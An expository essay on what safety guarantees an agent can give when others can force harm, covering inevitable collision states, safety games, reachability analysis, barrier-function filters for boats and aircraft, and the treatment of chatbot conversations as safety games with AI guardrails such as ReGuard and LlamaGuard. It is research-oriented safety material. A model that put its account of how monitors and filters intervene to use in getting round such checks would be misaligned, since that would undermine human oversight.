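# What safety an AI agent can guarantee when others can force harm

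## When one agent alone cannot prevent harm

A safety guarantee is a promise that some harm will not happen, such as a robot arm striking a worker or a delivery vehicle running someone over. Engineers can often make and keep this promise for a machine that works alone in a closed cell. It is much harder to do so for a machine that works among people, vehicles and other machines, because some harms depend on their choices as much as on its own. Roboticists have worked this problem out in the most detail, mainly for collisions, though little in their definitions is specific to collisions.

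In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They show that a self-driving car cannot always guarantee this, using the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. If it swerves, it hits a car beside it, and if it simply drives on, any of the surrounding drivers can still steer into it. They also point out that a manufacturer cannot practically forbid the car to get into this position, because every highway with more than two lanes produces it and the ban would amount to leaving the car in the parking lot.

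In this scene, the car cannot guarantee its safe arrival by itself, even though no sensor has failed, no driver has made a mistake, and it will very probably get home.

### What a guarantee consists of

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position, heading and speed of a car and of everything around it. A *trajectory* is the series of states that results when the agent applies a sequence of controls, such as braking and steering. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024), which studies robots that work beside humans, defines it as a function from the history of play to an action. Unlike a trajectory, which is a plan that stays the same whatever others do, a strategy can respond to them, and part of the argument below depends on this difference.

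A guarantee consists of a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and an argument or check that it holds under them. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors give an example for a single-lane road. The property is that a car never runs into the one ahead. They assume that the car ahead never reverses and never brakes harder than a stated limit. The argument is an induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, a prescribed braking response keeps the two cars apart until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the front car brakes harder than the limit, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. Raising the limit to infinity would cover that case, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow normally.

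Logicians write the same structure in one line. Let $\sigma$ be the agent's strategy, $\tau$ a strategy of everyone else, $E$ the assumption about them and $\varphi$ the property. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, say that $\sigma$ enforces $\varphi$ under $E$ when

$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ that enforces } E,\ \text{ the play of } \sigma \text{ against } \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi .$$

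The agent chooses $\sigma$ but not $\tau$. Its designers can only assume that $\tau$ falls within a narrower range, and the guarantee is then no more reliable than that assumption.

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) complained that other roboticists took safety for granted, never formally defined it and seldom stated the conditions under which their systems provided it. He pointed to five robots that had moved through crowds for a significant time without noticeable collision problems: the guides Minerva at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, Rhino at a museum in Bonn, Robox at the Swiss national exhibition and Rackham at a space museum in Toulouse, and an automated wheelchair called MAid in the main station in Ulm. Yet the guides' software treated walking people as stationary, and the wheelchair's software ignored any collision beyond a set time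 ahead. Fraichard conjectured that collisions had failed to happen "because and only because people took care of the collision avoidance", and that the outcome could have been different among blind people. He ran no experiment to test this, but even without one, a clean record among people who avoid collisions does not show that a robot can guarantee safety.

### Inevitable collision states

To say precisely when a robot is past saving, Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, introduced the concept in their title. An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision with some obstacle eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows. In the notation of Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2008), in *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker*, slightly simplified, a state $s$ is an inevitable collision state exactly when

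$$\forall u\ \ \exists t\ \ \exists i:\quad A(u(s,t)) \cap B_i(t) \neq \emptyset .$$

Here $u$ is an infinite sequence of controls starting now, and $u(s,t)$ is the state it leads to from $s$ at time $t$. $A(\cdot)$ is the space the robot fills in that state, and $B_i(t)$ is the space obstacle $i$ fills at time $t$. The formula means that under every control sequence, the robot overlaps with some obstacle at some time.

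The set includes far more than actual collisions. In the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash. The set also includes a plane that has flown into a network of caves too tight to turn in, and a plane still outside that can no longer avoid the entrance. A car stuck in a dead-end alley is not in the set, because it can stop and stay where it is, provided that standing still is harmless.

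Braking is the simplest example. Suppose a robot is moving at speed $v$ on a straight track, where it cannot swerve, and can brake at rate $a$. It needs $v/a$ seconds and $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. At 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², that is two seconds and 10 metres, so any state in which a fixed object is less than 10 metres ahead is an inevitable collision state. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 m/s it is 40 metres.

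Now let the object approach at a steady $v_b$ = 5 m/s. Stopping no longer helps, since the object will hit a stationary robot as surely as a moving one. The robot has to brake, shift into reverse and back away until it matches the object's 5 m/s. Fraichard gives the distance this takes as

$$d = \frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a} = \frac{(10+5)^2}{2\cdot 5} = 22.5 \text{ m}.$$

During the three-second manoeuvre, the robot rolls 10 metres forward while it brakes and then 2.5 metres back, a net advance of 7.5 metres. The object covers 15 metres in the same time, so the robot needs a gap of at least 22.5 metres. A robot whose software treats the object as stationary will accept a gap of 12 or 20 metres, although it cannot avoid a collision from either distance.

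Software that knows the object's speed can still miss a collision if it looks only a short time ahead. If the same robot starts 22 metres from the object and brakes as hard as it can, it stops after two seconds with 2 metres to spare. A planner that examines only those two seconds will find no collision, but the object hits the robot about half a second later, even though the robot is by then reversing at full power.

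How far ahead is far enough? Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, answers with a robot in a trash compactor. He sets aside broken brakes, software bugs and faulty perception, and looks only at the decisions of a robot that works properly and sees its situation correctly. A plate at distance $d_1$ closes on the robot at constant speed $v_1$ and will crush it against a fixed plate at time $t_c = d_1/v_1$. The robot can slide left or right at up to $v_{max}$, and the nearest exit is $l_1$ away, so that escaping takes at least $\delta_e = l_1/v_{max}$. It follows that the robot must be on its way before $t_c - \delta_e$, and the time $\delta_d$ that it spends deciding must satisfy

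$$\delta_d < t_c - \delta_e .$$

The look-ahead follows by the same bookkeeping. If the planner examines the next $\delta_h$ seconds, the crush first appears in its forecast at $t_c - \delta_h$. The decision and the escape both have to fit into what remains, which gives

$$\delta_h \geq \delta_d + \delta_e .$$

Suppose the plate is 6 metres away and moves at 0.5 m/s, and the robot is 4 metres from the exit and moves at 1 m/s. The plate would crush the robot at 12 seconds, and the robot needs 4 seconds to escape, so it must leave by 8 seconds. If the computation takes one second, a look-ahead of 5 seconds is just enough, but with 4 seconds the robot detects the danger too late to escape. The designer controls neither the permitted decision time nor the required look-ahead. The permitted decision time shrinks towards zero if the plate is close or fast, and the required look-ahead grows without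 limit as the plate gets wider and slower, which is why the definition of an inevitable collision state uses trajectories of infinite duration.

A second moving plate brings out another property. Let it follow the first after a short delay, shifted somewhat to the left. From certain positions the robot could escape the first plate by going left, if the first were the only one, and could escape the second by going right, if the second were the only one. With both in play, each exit leads under the other plate. The position is an inevitable collision state for the pair and for neither plate alone. Write $\text{ICS}(B_i,u)$ for the states from which control sequence $u$ runs into obstacle $i$. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard show that the set for all obstacles together is the one on the left below, while pooling the sets for single obstacles yields only the one on the right:

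$$\bigcap_{u}\bigcup_{i}\text{ICS}(B_i,u)\ \ \supseteq\ \ \bigcup_{i}\bigcap_{u}\text{ICS}(B_i,u).$$

Requiring every trajectory from a state to hit the same obstacle is a stronger condition than requiring every trajectory to hit some obstacle, so fewer states meet it. A planner that checks obstacles one at a time can therefore find that each is avoidable and still enter a state where a collision is inevitable. Checking all the obstacles together takes a lot of computation. *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (Althoff, Brand and colleagues, 2011) notes that the whole calculation usually has to start again when another object appears, and proposes a method that adds obstacles in sequence.

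A computer cannot test every trajectory because there are infinitely many. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard test a chosen few, mostly braking and manoeuvres that imitate an obstacle's own motion. Their method may classify a state as unsafe because it didn't test the trajectory that offers an escape, but if the forecast is correct, it will never classify a state as safe when no escape exists.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

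In the formula for inevitable collision states, the positions $B_i(t)$ are a fixed function of time, which suits the plates of a compactor but not drivers, who can choose how to move. When others can choose, calling a harm unavoidable can mean three things. It can mean that the agent cannot avoid the harm *given one particular future of the others*, which is what the formula expresses. It can mean that *the others can force it*, since for any strategy the agent adopts, they have some behaviour that defeats it. Or it can mean that *no joint behaviour averts it*, even if everyone cooperates fully.

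The order of the quantifiers keeps these apart. With $\sigma$ for the agent's strategies, $\tau$ for the others' and $\tau_0$ for the one behaviour in the forecast, they read:

- harm given one future: for every $\sigma$, harm follows against $\tau_0$;
- harm that others can force: for every $\sigma$ there is a $\tau$ with which harm follows;
- harm that nothing averts: for every $\sigma$ and every $\tau$, harm follows.

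If no joint behaviour averts the harm, the agent cannot avert it under any single forecast. If the harm is certain under a forecast that the others can carry out, they can force the harm by doing so. Neither converse holds, and much confusion about "inevitable" accidents comes from assuming otherwise.

Researchers who treat such situations as games sort states into three kinds. In a *winning* state, the agent has a strategy that prevents harm whatever the others do. In a *pending* state, the others can force harm, but some combination of their behaviour and the agent's avoids it. In a *losing* state, harm follows whatever anyone does. Aminof and his co-authors assign these states the values +1, 0 and −1. Older papers can use "losing" more broadly. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) follows the classical usage, in which every state that is not winning is losing, so its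 losing states include many from which the agent may well avoid harm.

A variant of the braking robot example shows all three. The oncoming object is now a vehicle whose driver never exceeds 5 m/s, can brake at the same 5 m/s² and cannot reverse, and the track behind the robot is empty. The driver needs 2.5 metres to stop and the robot needs 10, so together they need 12.5 metres.

| Gap at the start | If the vehicle is certain to keep coming at 5 m/s | If its driver is free to brake or not |
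|---|---|---|
| More than 22.5 m | Robot can escape | Winning |
| Between 12.5 and 22.5 m | Inevitable collision state | Pending |
| Less than 12.5 m | Inevitable collision state | Losing |

At 15 metres, the collision is inevitable according to the forecast, but the other driver can still prevent it by touching the brake. Whether a collision is classed as inevitable therefore depends on the forecast as much as on the positions and speeds.

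Muvvala and Lahijanian describe a milder case than the boxed-in car, in which a robot has to carry a box to a goal while a human within reach can always interfere. No strategy guarantees delivery, but a robot that refuses to start for that reason is useless. For each state, they compute the lowest total cost the robot can guarantee against the worst human and the lowest it can reach with a helpful one. A state is winning if the cost is finite even against the worst human, losing if it is infinite even with a helpful one, and pending if it is finite when the human helps but infinite when the human obstructs. The boxed-in car is in a pending state because its neighbours can hit it but on most days stay in their lanes.

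In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) calculated that two hostile cars in a single lane can eliminate all the winning states of a car between them. They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a standard technique that finds the states from which a controller can stay within bounds against the worst possible disturbance. With one hostile car in front, there was a region of safe states. Adding a second hostile car behind left no safe states, even though the middle car could brake and accelerate harder than either of the others (limits of 2 against 1.5). Safe states reappeared when the researchers replaced the hostile follower with one that obeys a common model of human car-following, in which only the reaction time could vary against the middle car. This stronger assumption about one driver turned pending states into winning ones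 without any change to the middle car or the road. The researchers call the paper work in progress and warn that a model of this kind will fail to capture how some people drive.

### Why nobody can promise absolute safety among people

Fraichard generalises the point in *Motion Safety with People* (2015), where he argues that a robot sharing its space with people cannot guarantee absolute motion safety, meaning that no collision will ever happen. Avoiding inevitable collision states requires a model of the future. If that model predicts a single path for each person, the guarantee fails as soon as someone leaves their path. A conservative model avoids this problem by including everything people could do, not only what they are likely to do. For each person, it gives the set of all places they could have reached by a given time.

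The region a person might occupy grows with time. Someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s may be anywhere within 15 metres after ten seconds and anywhere within 90 metres after a minute. The definition of an inevitable collision state covers all future time, so this region eventually fills the whole workspace and every trajectory leads into it. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, even that of a robot parked in an otherwise empty hall with one visitor at the far end, and a planner required to avoid such states has no allowed options.

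The conclusion is right, I think most readers will grant, but the argument as it stands proves less than it seems to.

No trajectory fixed in advance is safe against everything people might do. A robot whose strategy is to watch people and react may still be able to avoid a collision, because a person who might occupy a place can't necessarily force a collision there.

A conservative model can classify a state as an inevitable collision state even when the agent can avoid collision forever, as an old puzzle shows. A lion and a man, both treated as points with the same top speed, are in a closed circular arena. The lion can reach any spot in it, so under such a model every state of the man is an inevitable collision state. In 1952, however, Besicovitch found a strategy with which the man survives forever. The accepted answer had been that the lion wins by staying on the same radius as the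 man, because this catches a man who runs along the wall within a quarter of a circle. *Lion and Man* (2009) traces the mistake to the assumption that the man should keep to the wall.

For the region to grow, there must also be walls, or people on more than one side of the robot. On open ground, a robot as fast as the people around it can get away unless they surround it. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011) gives the short proof. If the evader is not inside the convex hull of its pursuers (the shape that a rubber band around them would enclose), some straight line through its position has all of them on one side. The evader escapes by running at full speed at right angles to that line, away from the pursuers.

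Fraichard's conclusion has better support than his argument gives it, because a few people can often force harm that one person cannot. *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (2020) recalls that two lions are enough to catch the man in the arena. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) shows how pursuers who have encircled an evader in the open plane can capture it in finite time if they know its top speed, even without knowing its current speed or heading. This makes the earlier example of the boxed-in car precise. Speed can reverse the result. The 2020 paper also proves that a man even slightly faster than the lions can escape any countable set of them in the open plane, even an infinite one, as long as he does not start at the same point as a lion. But a robot in a corridor or a car in traffic has no open plane, and its stopping distance grows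 with the square of its speed. Most machines that move among people must pass through some pending states, and better planning cannot make those states winning.

Engineers run into this problem well before the theoretical limit. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that the set of inevitable collision states in crowds is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. As a compromise, the planner in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) treats other drivers as adversaries for only part of the time ahead, when hostile behaviour is most likely. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* that planners that limit collision risk in their optimisation still run out of feasible plans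 as uncertainty compounds.

### Five replies

Fraichard's own advice was "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and there are several ways to guarantee less. The most demanding is to keep the agent safe against everything others can do by keeping it within winning states wherever any exist. Passive safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees freedom from fault, meaning that the agent will never break the rules of care that determine who is responsible for a harm. Planners with probabilistic models limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. Finally, an agent can guarantee that it will never miss a chance to prevent harm by following a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy beats. Aminof and his co-authors point out that such a strategy always exists.

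## Guaranteeing safety against everything others can do

Suppose the maker of a delivery robot promises that it will hit nobody, provided that nobody tries to get hit. The promise may be useful when people are merely careless, but it is useless against someone who wants a collision, because that person decides whether the condition holds. The main argument for the worst-case view is that if hostile behaviour is possible, only a promise that covers it deserves to be called a guarantee. Statistics about ordinary behaviour are little help, since an attacker can deliberately do every time what one passer-by in a million does by accident.

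The worst-case view only requires designers to know what others are able to do, such as how fast a person can run, and not what anyone wants. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) apply the same reasoning to chatbots in *Human-AI Safety*. They argue that because an AI system is always uncertain about its user's state of mind, it should have to keep the user safe whatever the user might conceivably do.

An agent that makes this promise has to stay within winning states, and its designers therefore have to find out which states those are.

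### Working backwards from harm

A *safety game* has two players, the agent and everyone else, whom the designers treat as a single opponent. The agent wins if play never enters a set $F$ of harmful states. To find the states from which the opponent can force harm, one starts with $F$ itself and works backwards. Write $f(s,u,d)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent does $u$ and the others respond with $d$. Then

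$$L_0 = F, \qquad L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } u \text{ there is a } d \text{ with } f(s,u,d) \in L_k \,\}.$$

The set $L_k$ contains the states from which the others can force harm within $k$ rounds. With finitely many states, the sets eventually stop growing, and every state outside them is a winning state.

In a small example, an agent is trying to leave a corridor whose cells are numbered so that cell 1 is next to the exit. Each turn, the agent moves one cell towards the exit, and then a pursuer moves up to two cells. The harm is contact, which means both are in the same cell. A pursuer between the agent and the exit can cause contact just by waiting, so the table covers only pursuers that start level with the agent or behind it.

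| Agent's cell | Contact already | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 | Agent is safe if the pursuer is at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 or higher |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | – | – | 4 or higher |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 6 or higher |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or higher |

The general rule follows from counting turns. After $k$ turns, an agent that started at cell $a$ is at $a-k$, and a pursuer that started at $p$ can have reached $p-2k$, so it can catch up once $k \geq p-a$. The agent leaves the corridor on turn $a$, which gives the pursuer only $a-1$ turns to catch it. The pursuer can therefore force contact exactly when $p-a \leq a-1$, that is, when it starts at cell $2a-1$ or lower.

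With the agent at cell 4 and the pursuer at cell 7, nothing bad can happen in the next two turns, but the pursuer can force contact on the third. The state is pending because the agent can escape if the pursuer hesitates for a single turn.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, recalls the classical result that the time needed to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. But the number of states grows quickly as pursuers are added. A corridor of 100 cells has 10,000 combinations of positions for the agent and one pursuer, and a million with a second pursuer.

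### The continuous version

Vehicles do not move in cells, and near misses differ in how near they are. Both points call for a number where the game above has only a yes or no. Let $\ell(s)$ be the present margin, meaning the distance from harm, and let $V(s)$ be the smallest margin the agent will ever have if both sides play as well as they can. Then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

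In the corridor, the margin is the number of cells by which the pursuer trails the agent. If the agent is at cell $a$ and the pursuer is at cell $p \geq 2a-1$, then $V = p-2a+1$. For example, if the agent is at cell 4 and the pursuer is at cell 10, then $V = 3$, so the pursuer can get no closer than three cells.

In continuous time, $f(x,u,d)$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and the rule for $V$ becomes a differential equation, which engineers solve backwards from the end of the period they care about:

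$$\min\Big\{\partial_t V + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ \ell(x) - V\Big\} = 0 .$$

At each state, either the worst moment is now and $V$ equals the present margin, or it lies ahead and $V$ stays constant while both sides play their best. This method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Bahati, Gibson and Bayen applied to the car between two hostile ones. The region where $V$ is negative is called the *backward reachable tube*, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines as every state from which the system will enter the failure set under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. The same calculation yields a control policy that keeps the system safe if it starts outside the tube.

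The method also lets the adversary choose its action knowing the agent's current one, an advantage that *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as instantaneous. The pursuer in the corridor has the same advantage because it moves second. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that nobody need actually react that fast. Of all the things that could happen, one will be the worst for whatever the agent has just chosen, and the guarantee has to cover that one too.

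This guarantee takes a lot of computation. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) describes the need to solve the equation on a grid over all states as a serious drawback for large systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with three dimensions needs a million points. An aircraft described by its position, two angles and speed has six dimensions, so the grid needs a trillion points for that aircraft alone.

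### Plans and reactions

Safety games let the agent react, whereas the argument against absolute safety among people assumed a trajectory fixed in advance. Suppose an agent and a pursuer start on opposite sides of a closed ring of 12 cells, and each can move one cell per turn or stay put. If the agent commits to a list of moves, then after six turns the pursuer can be in any cell, including the one the list prescribes for the agent, so every list fails against some behaviour of the pursuer. If the agent instead sees each of the pursuer's moves before choosing its own, it can stay put until the pursuer takes a step, then take a step in the same direction round the ring. The pursuer then never gets closer than five cells, even though the agent is no faster.

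Reacting does not always help, though. If a second pursuer joins the ring and the two approach from opposite sides, every step away from one is a step towards the other, so no strategy saves the agent. No strategy saves the boxed-in car either.

A strategy also depends on the agent seeing what others do in time to respond. Cano Córdoba studies agents that observe the game some turns late. Such an agent must choose an action that is safe in every state the game might have reached since its last observation. Remembering its own recent actions helps, because they narrow down the possible states. If the agent has any winning strategy, it has one that requires remembering only as many of its own actions as there are turns of delay. But the number of situations to examine grows exponentially with the delay.

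### Safety filters

An agent that only flees is of little use. Suppose the agent in the original corridor has a job to do in its cell and may wait there. The pursuer gains two cells each turn the agent waits, so waiting is safe only if the pursuer is at cell $2a+2$ or higher. At cell 4, the agent can wait one turn if the pursuer is at cell 10, but must leave if the pursuer is at cell 9. If the agent sees the pursuer's position one turn late, the pursuer may be two cells closer than it appears, so the agent can wait only when it sees the pursuer at cell 12 or higher.

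A *safety filter* is a component that runs this kind of check on every action an agent proposes. Bajcsy and Fisac divide it into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. In the corridor, the fallback is to run for the exit. The monitor tests whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed action. If it would, the intervention rule allows the action; otherwise, the rule substitutes a safe one.

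A filtered system that starts in a state the monitor has correctly judged safe never enters the failure set. The proof is by induction. If the filter approves an action, the fallback still works afterwards, and if it rejects the action, it can use the fallback, which the previous check showed to work. The proof does not depend on the component that proposes the actions, which may be a large neural network that nobody understands. It does require that the monitor is accurate and that others do only what the model allows for.

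A poor fallback leaves the agent less freedom. If the fallback in the corridor waited a turn before running, it would work only against pursuers at cell $2a+2$ or higher, so the filter would have to intervene sooner. Solving the safety game gives the best fallback and therefore the filter that interferes least.

### Hostile boats and aircraft

Engineers who cannot solve the whole game often use a condition that they can check at each instant. They choose a function $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and allow only controls under which $\dot h \geq -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary $h$ may not fall at all. Such an $h$ is a *control barrier function*. An adversarial barrier function also subtracts in advance the most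 damage that others could do:

$$\dot h_{\text{own}}(u) - \sigma_{\text{others}} - \sigma_{\text{noise}} \ \geq\ -\alpha(h).$$

The first term is the change in $h$ from the agent's own motion and control, and the other two are the largest reductions that the other vehicles and random disturbances could cause. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the system in the safe set against every pursuer within the stated limits.

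In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on uncrewed boats. They assume that each boat knows its neighbours' positions and headings, knows or overestimates their top speeds and turning rates, and can move at least as fast as they can.

Their barrier function is $h = r^2 - 15^2$, where $r$ is the distance between two boats in metres, and they set $\alpha(h) = h$. Suppose the boats are points that can move in any direction, and the neighbour can travel at up to 2 m/s. At 20 metres, $h$ is 175 and the gap may shrink at up to 4.4 m/s, so the condition does not restrict a boat with the same top speed. At 16 metres, $h$ is 31 and the gap may shrink at no more than 0.97 m/s. Since the neighbour could close at 2 m/s, the boat must back away at just over 1 m/s. At 15 metres it must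 retreat at the full 2 m/s, which is why the third assumption is necessary.

Paine and colleagues simulated boats repeatedly crossing a circle 64 metres wide from different sides. They recorded 100,000 encounters for each method and counted an approach within 3 metres as a collision and one within 10 metres as a near miss. Boats that followed only the maritime rules of the road had 34 collisions and 929 near misses. Boats that used only the barrier filter had no collisions and 174 near misses, but travelled 25% further than they would have alone. Boats that used both had no collisions and 13 near misses, and travelled 5.4% further.

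The simulated boats were all trying to avoid one another, so these figures do not measure performance against an enemy. The trials on the Charles River came a little closer to that. Three autonomous boats shared the circle for about an hour with a small boat whose driver deliberately ignored the rules at times and steered as straight as possible for the other side. The driver refused to give way but did not chase the other boats, which would have been much more dangerous. In the round that the paper plots, with only the barrier filter active, the autonomous boats avoided each other and the driver.

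The filter's guarantee also has a gap. It handles neighbours in pairs, and sometimes no control satisfies all the pairwise conditions at once. The software then relaxes the conditions it cannot meet.

Barthel Sorensen and colleagues simulated a chase in which eight aircraft flew between waypoints for 50,000 simulated seconds while three pursuers tried to ram them. For each pair of aircraft, their filter calculates how soon one could hit the other if it pursued at full effort and the other flew straight on. The filter requires this time to stay above a threshold. They compared this filter with one based on distance.

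| Collisions per 100 seconds | No pursuers | Pursuers with 0.9 times the top speed | Pursuers with 1.5 times the top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.170 | 5.10 | 6.69 |
| Filter based on distance | 0.034 | 0.240 | 5.08 |
| Filter based on time | 0.012 | 0.100 | 2.54 |

Against slower pursuers, the time-based filter prevented about 98% of the collisions. Against faster ones, its collision rate was half that of the competing method, but a collision still occurred about every 40 seconds.

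Even the slower pursuers scored hits because the version that flew differed from the one in the theorem. Calculating the true worst case takes too long, so the researchers assumed a particular style of pursuit and trained a neural network to estimate the resulting time. They say the guarantee does not carry over to this network, which can overestimate or underestimate the time. They could recover a guarantee against the assumed style of pursuit by training the network never to overestimate, but it would hold only while some control satisfies the condition.

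In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) also sent five of the faster pursuers after a single aircraft. They report 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds with the time-based filter and 16.2 with the distance-based one. They add that the aircraft violated the safety condition almost all the time and was usually trying to get back to safety. A filter can be very useful here, but it no longer guarantees safety in the worst case.

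### Conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating an exchange between a person and an AI system as a safety game too. The system's actions are its words or its online operations. The person's actions include typing a reply, rating an answer and buying something. The state is the system's internal representation of the situation, such as its encoding of the conversation so far. The failure set contains the states in which the system judges that one of the person's critical needs may have been violated, for example by injury or financial ruin. The system treats these needs as hard constraints and optimises for the person's other preferences.

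Their example is a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A system that looks ahead would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start. As in the corridor, the agent has to act while the danger is still several moves away.

To find the safe states, the designers would let the AI system play against a *virtual adversary*, which picks the worst replies and actions that the model of the person allows. A conversation is safe at a given point if

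$$\text{there is a policy } \pi^{AI} \text{ such that for every } \pi^{H} \text{ and every later time } t,\quad z_t \notin F,$$

where $z_t$ is the system's internal state and $\pi^H$ ranges over the permitted human policies. Since nobody can solve this game on a grid, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest approximating the solution by training the system and the adversary against each other.

The paper is a roadmap, and it describes the limits of what it can deliver. A chatbot may fail to notice that it has hurt someone, and the formula covers only failures the chatbot can recognise. Because some components are learned, the assurance will also be only statistical for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters remain possible.

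Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built and tested part of this scheme in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as unsafe, but an agent steering a car towards an obstacle cannot prevent a crash by refusing to answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both to predict whether an action would lead to failure later and to choose a better one. They call the trained model ReGuard.

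In the first test, a vehicle had to pass a field of obstacles. Each guardrail read a text description of the scene and chose every steering command itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a controller that had access to the true positions, prompted several general models to steer without training them for it, and trained a "myopic" model on another language model's verdicts about single actions.

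| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Four other general models | 22.3–31.7% | 68.2–76.8% |

The general models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well be smaller now. ReGuard overestimated how often its recovery policy would work, identifying only 56% of the actions from which that policy would fail to save the vehicle.

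The researchers then used ReGuard to filter the actions of other models that were driving, and compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, that they had retrained for this task. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could end the simulation when it detected danger, an option that a moving car doesn't have. It did not help more vehicles reach the goal. Pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly helped either, because it had learned to detect only actions that cause a crash on the next step, and by then the crash was often inevitable.

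A shopping test gave a less clear result. The agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

In the last test, the system could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice at dangerous moments, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard had an advantage because the researchers gave it the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

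These experiments support looking ahead and recovering, but they don't test the worst-case guarantee. Pandya and colleagues use a value function with no adversary. They mention the adversarial version only in a footnote, and none of their simulated drivers tries to crash. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether harm occurred, which many tasks for software agents lack.

### The charge of excessive caution

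Critics often complain that worst-case guarantees make agents timid. Bajcsy and Fisac agree that this describes much past work, and note that if avoiding failure were enough, we could leave the system switched off. Filters partly address this problem because they don't intervene until the last moment at which they can still keep the agent safe. But they help only where winning states exist, and there may be none against an opponent with unlimited powers.

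Their other reply is to declare an *operational design domain*, which states the conditions and the behaviour of others for which the guarantee holds. In studies of aircraft collision avoidance, for example, it limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. The agent then has to be safe only against what the domain includes. In the corridor, if the domain includes only pursuers that move at most one cell per turn, the agent is safe from every pursuer that starts behind it, even one in the next cell.

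I find this reply convincing for physical limits. A hostile pilot cannot exceed the engine's thrust, so a guarantee that assumes this limit still covers everything the pilot can do. Limits on conduct are different, and conversation needs them because words have no comparable physical limit. A user can also put a metal bowl in the microwave whatever the chatbot has said. If the virtual adversary may do anything a person can do, hardly any conversation is safe. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore allow designers to exclude reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences. The resulting guarantee can protect a child who does not know about the danger of metal in microwaves, but it no longer covers a user who knows and puts the bowl in anyway.

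## Guaranteeing less without trusting others: passive safety

An agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid collisions if others can force one. Some roboticists have restored the guarantee by making strong assumptions. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, recall proofs that a robot can always avoid collisions if its top speed is a multiple of everyone else's, or if moving objects only appear beyond a certain distance. They add that such conditions rarely hold in the real world.

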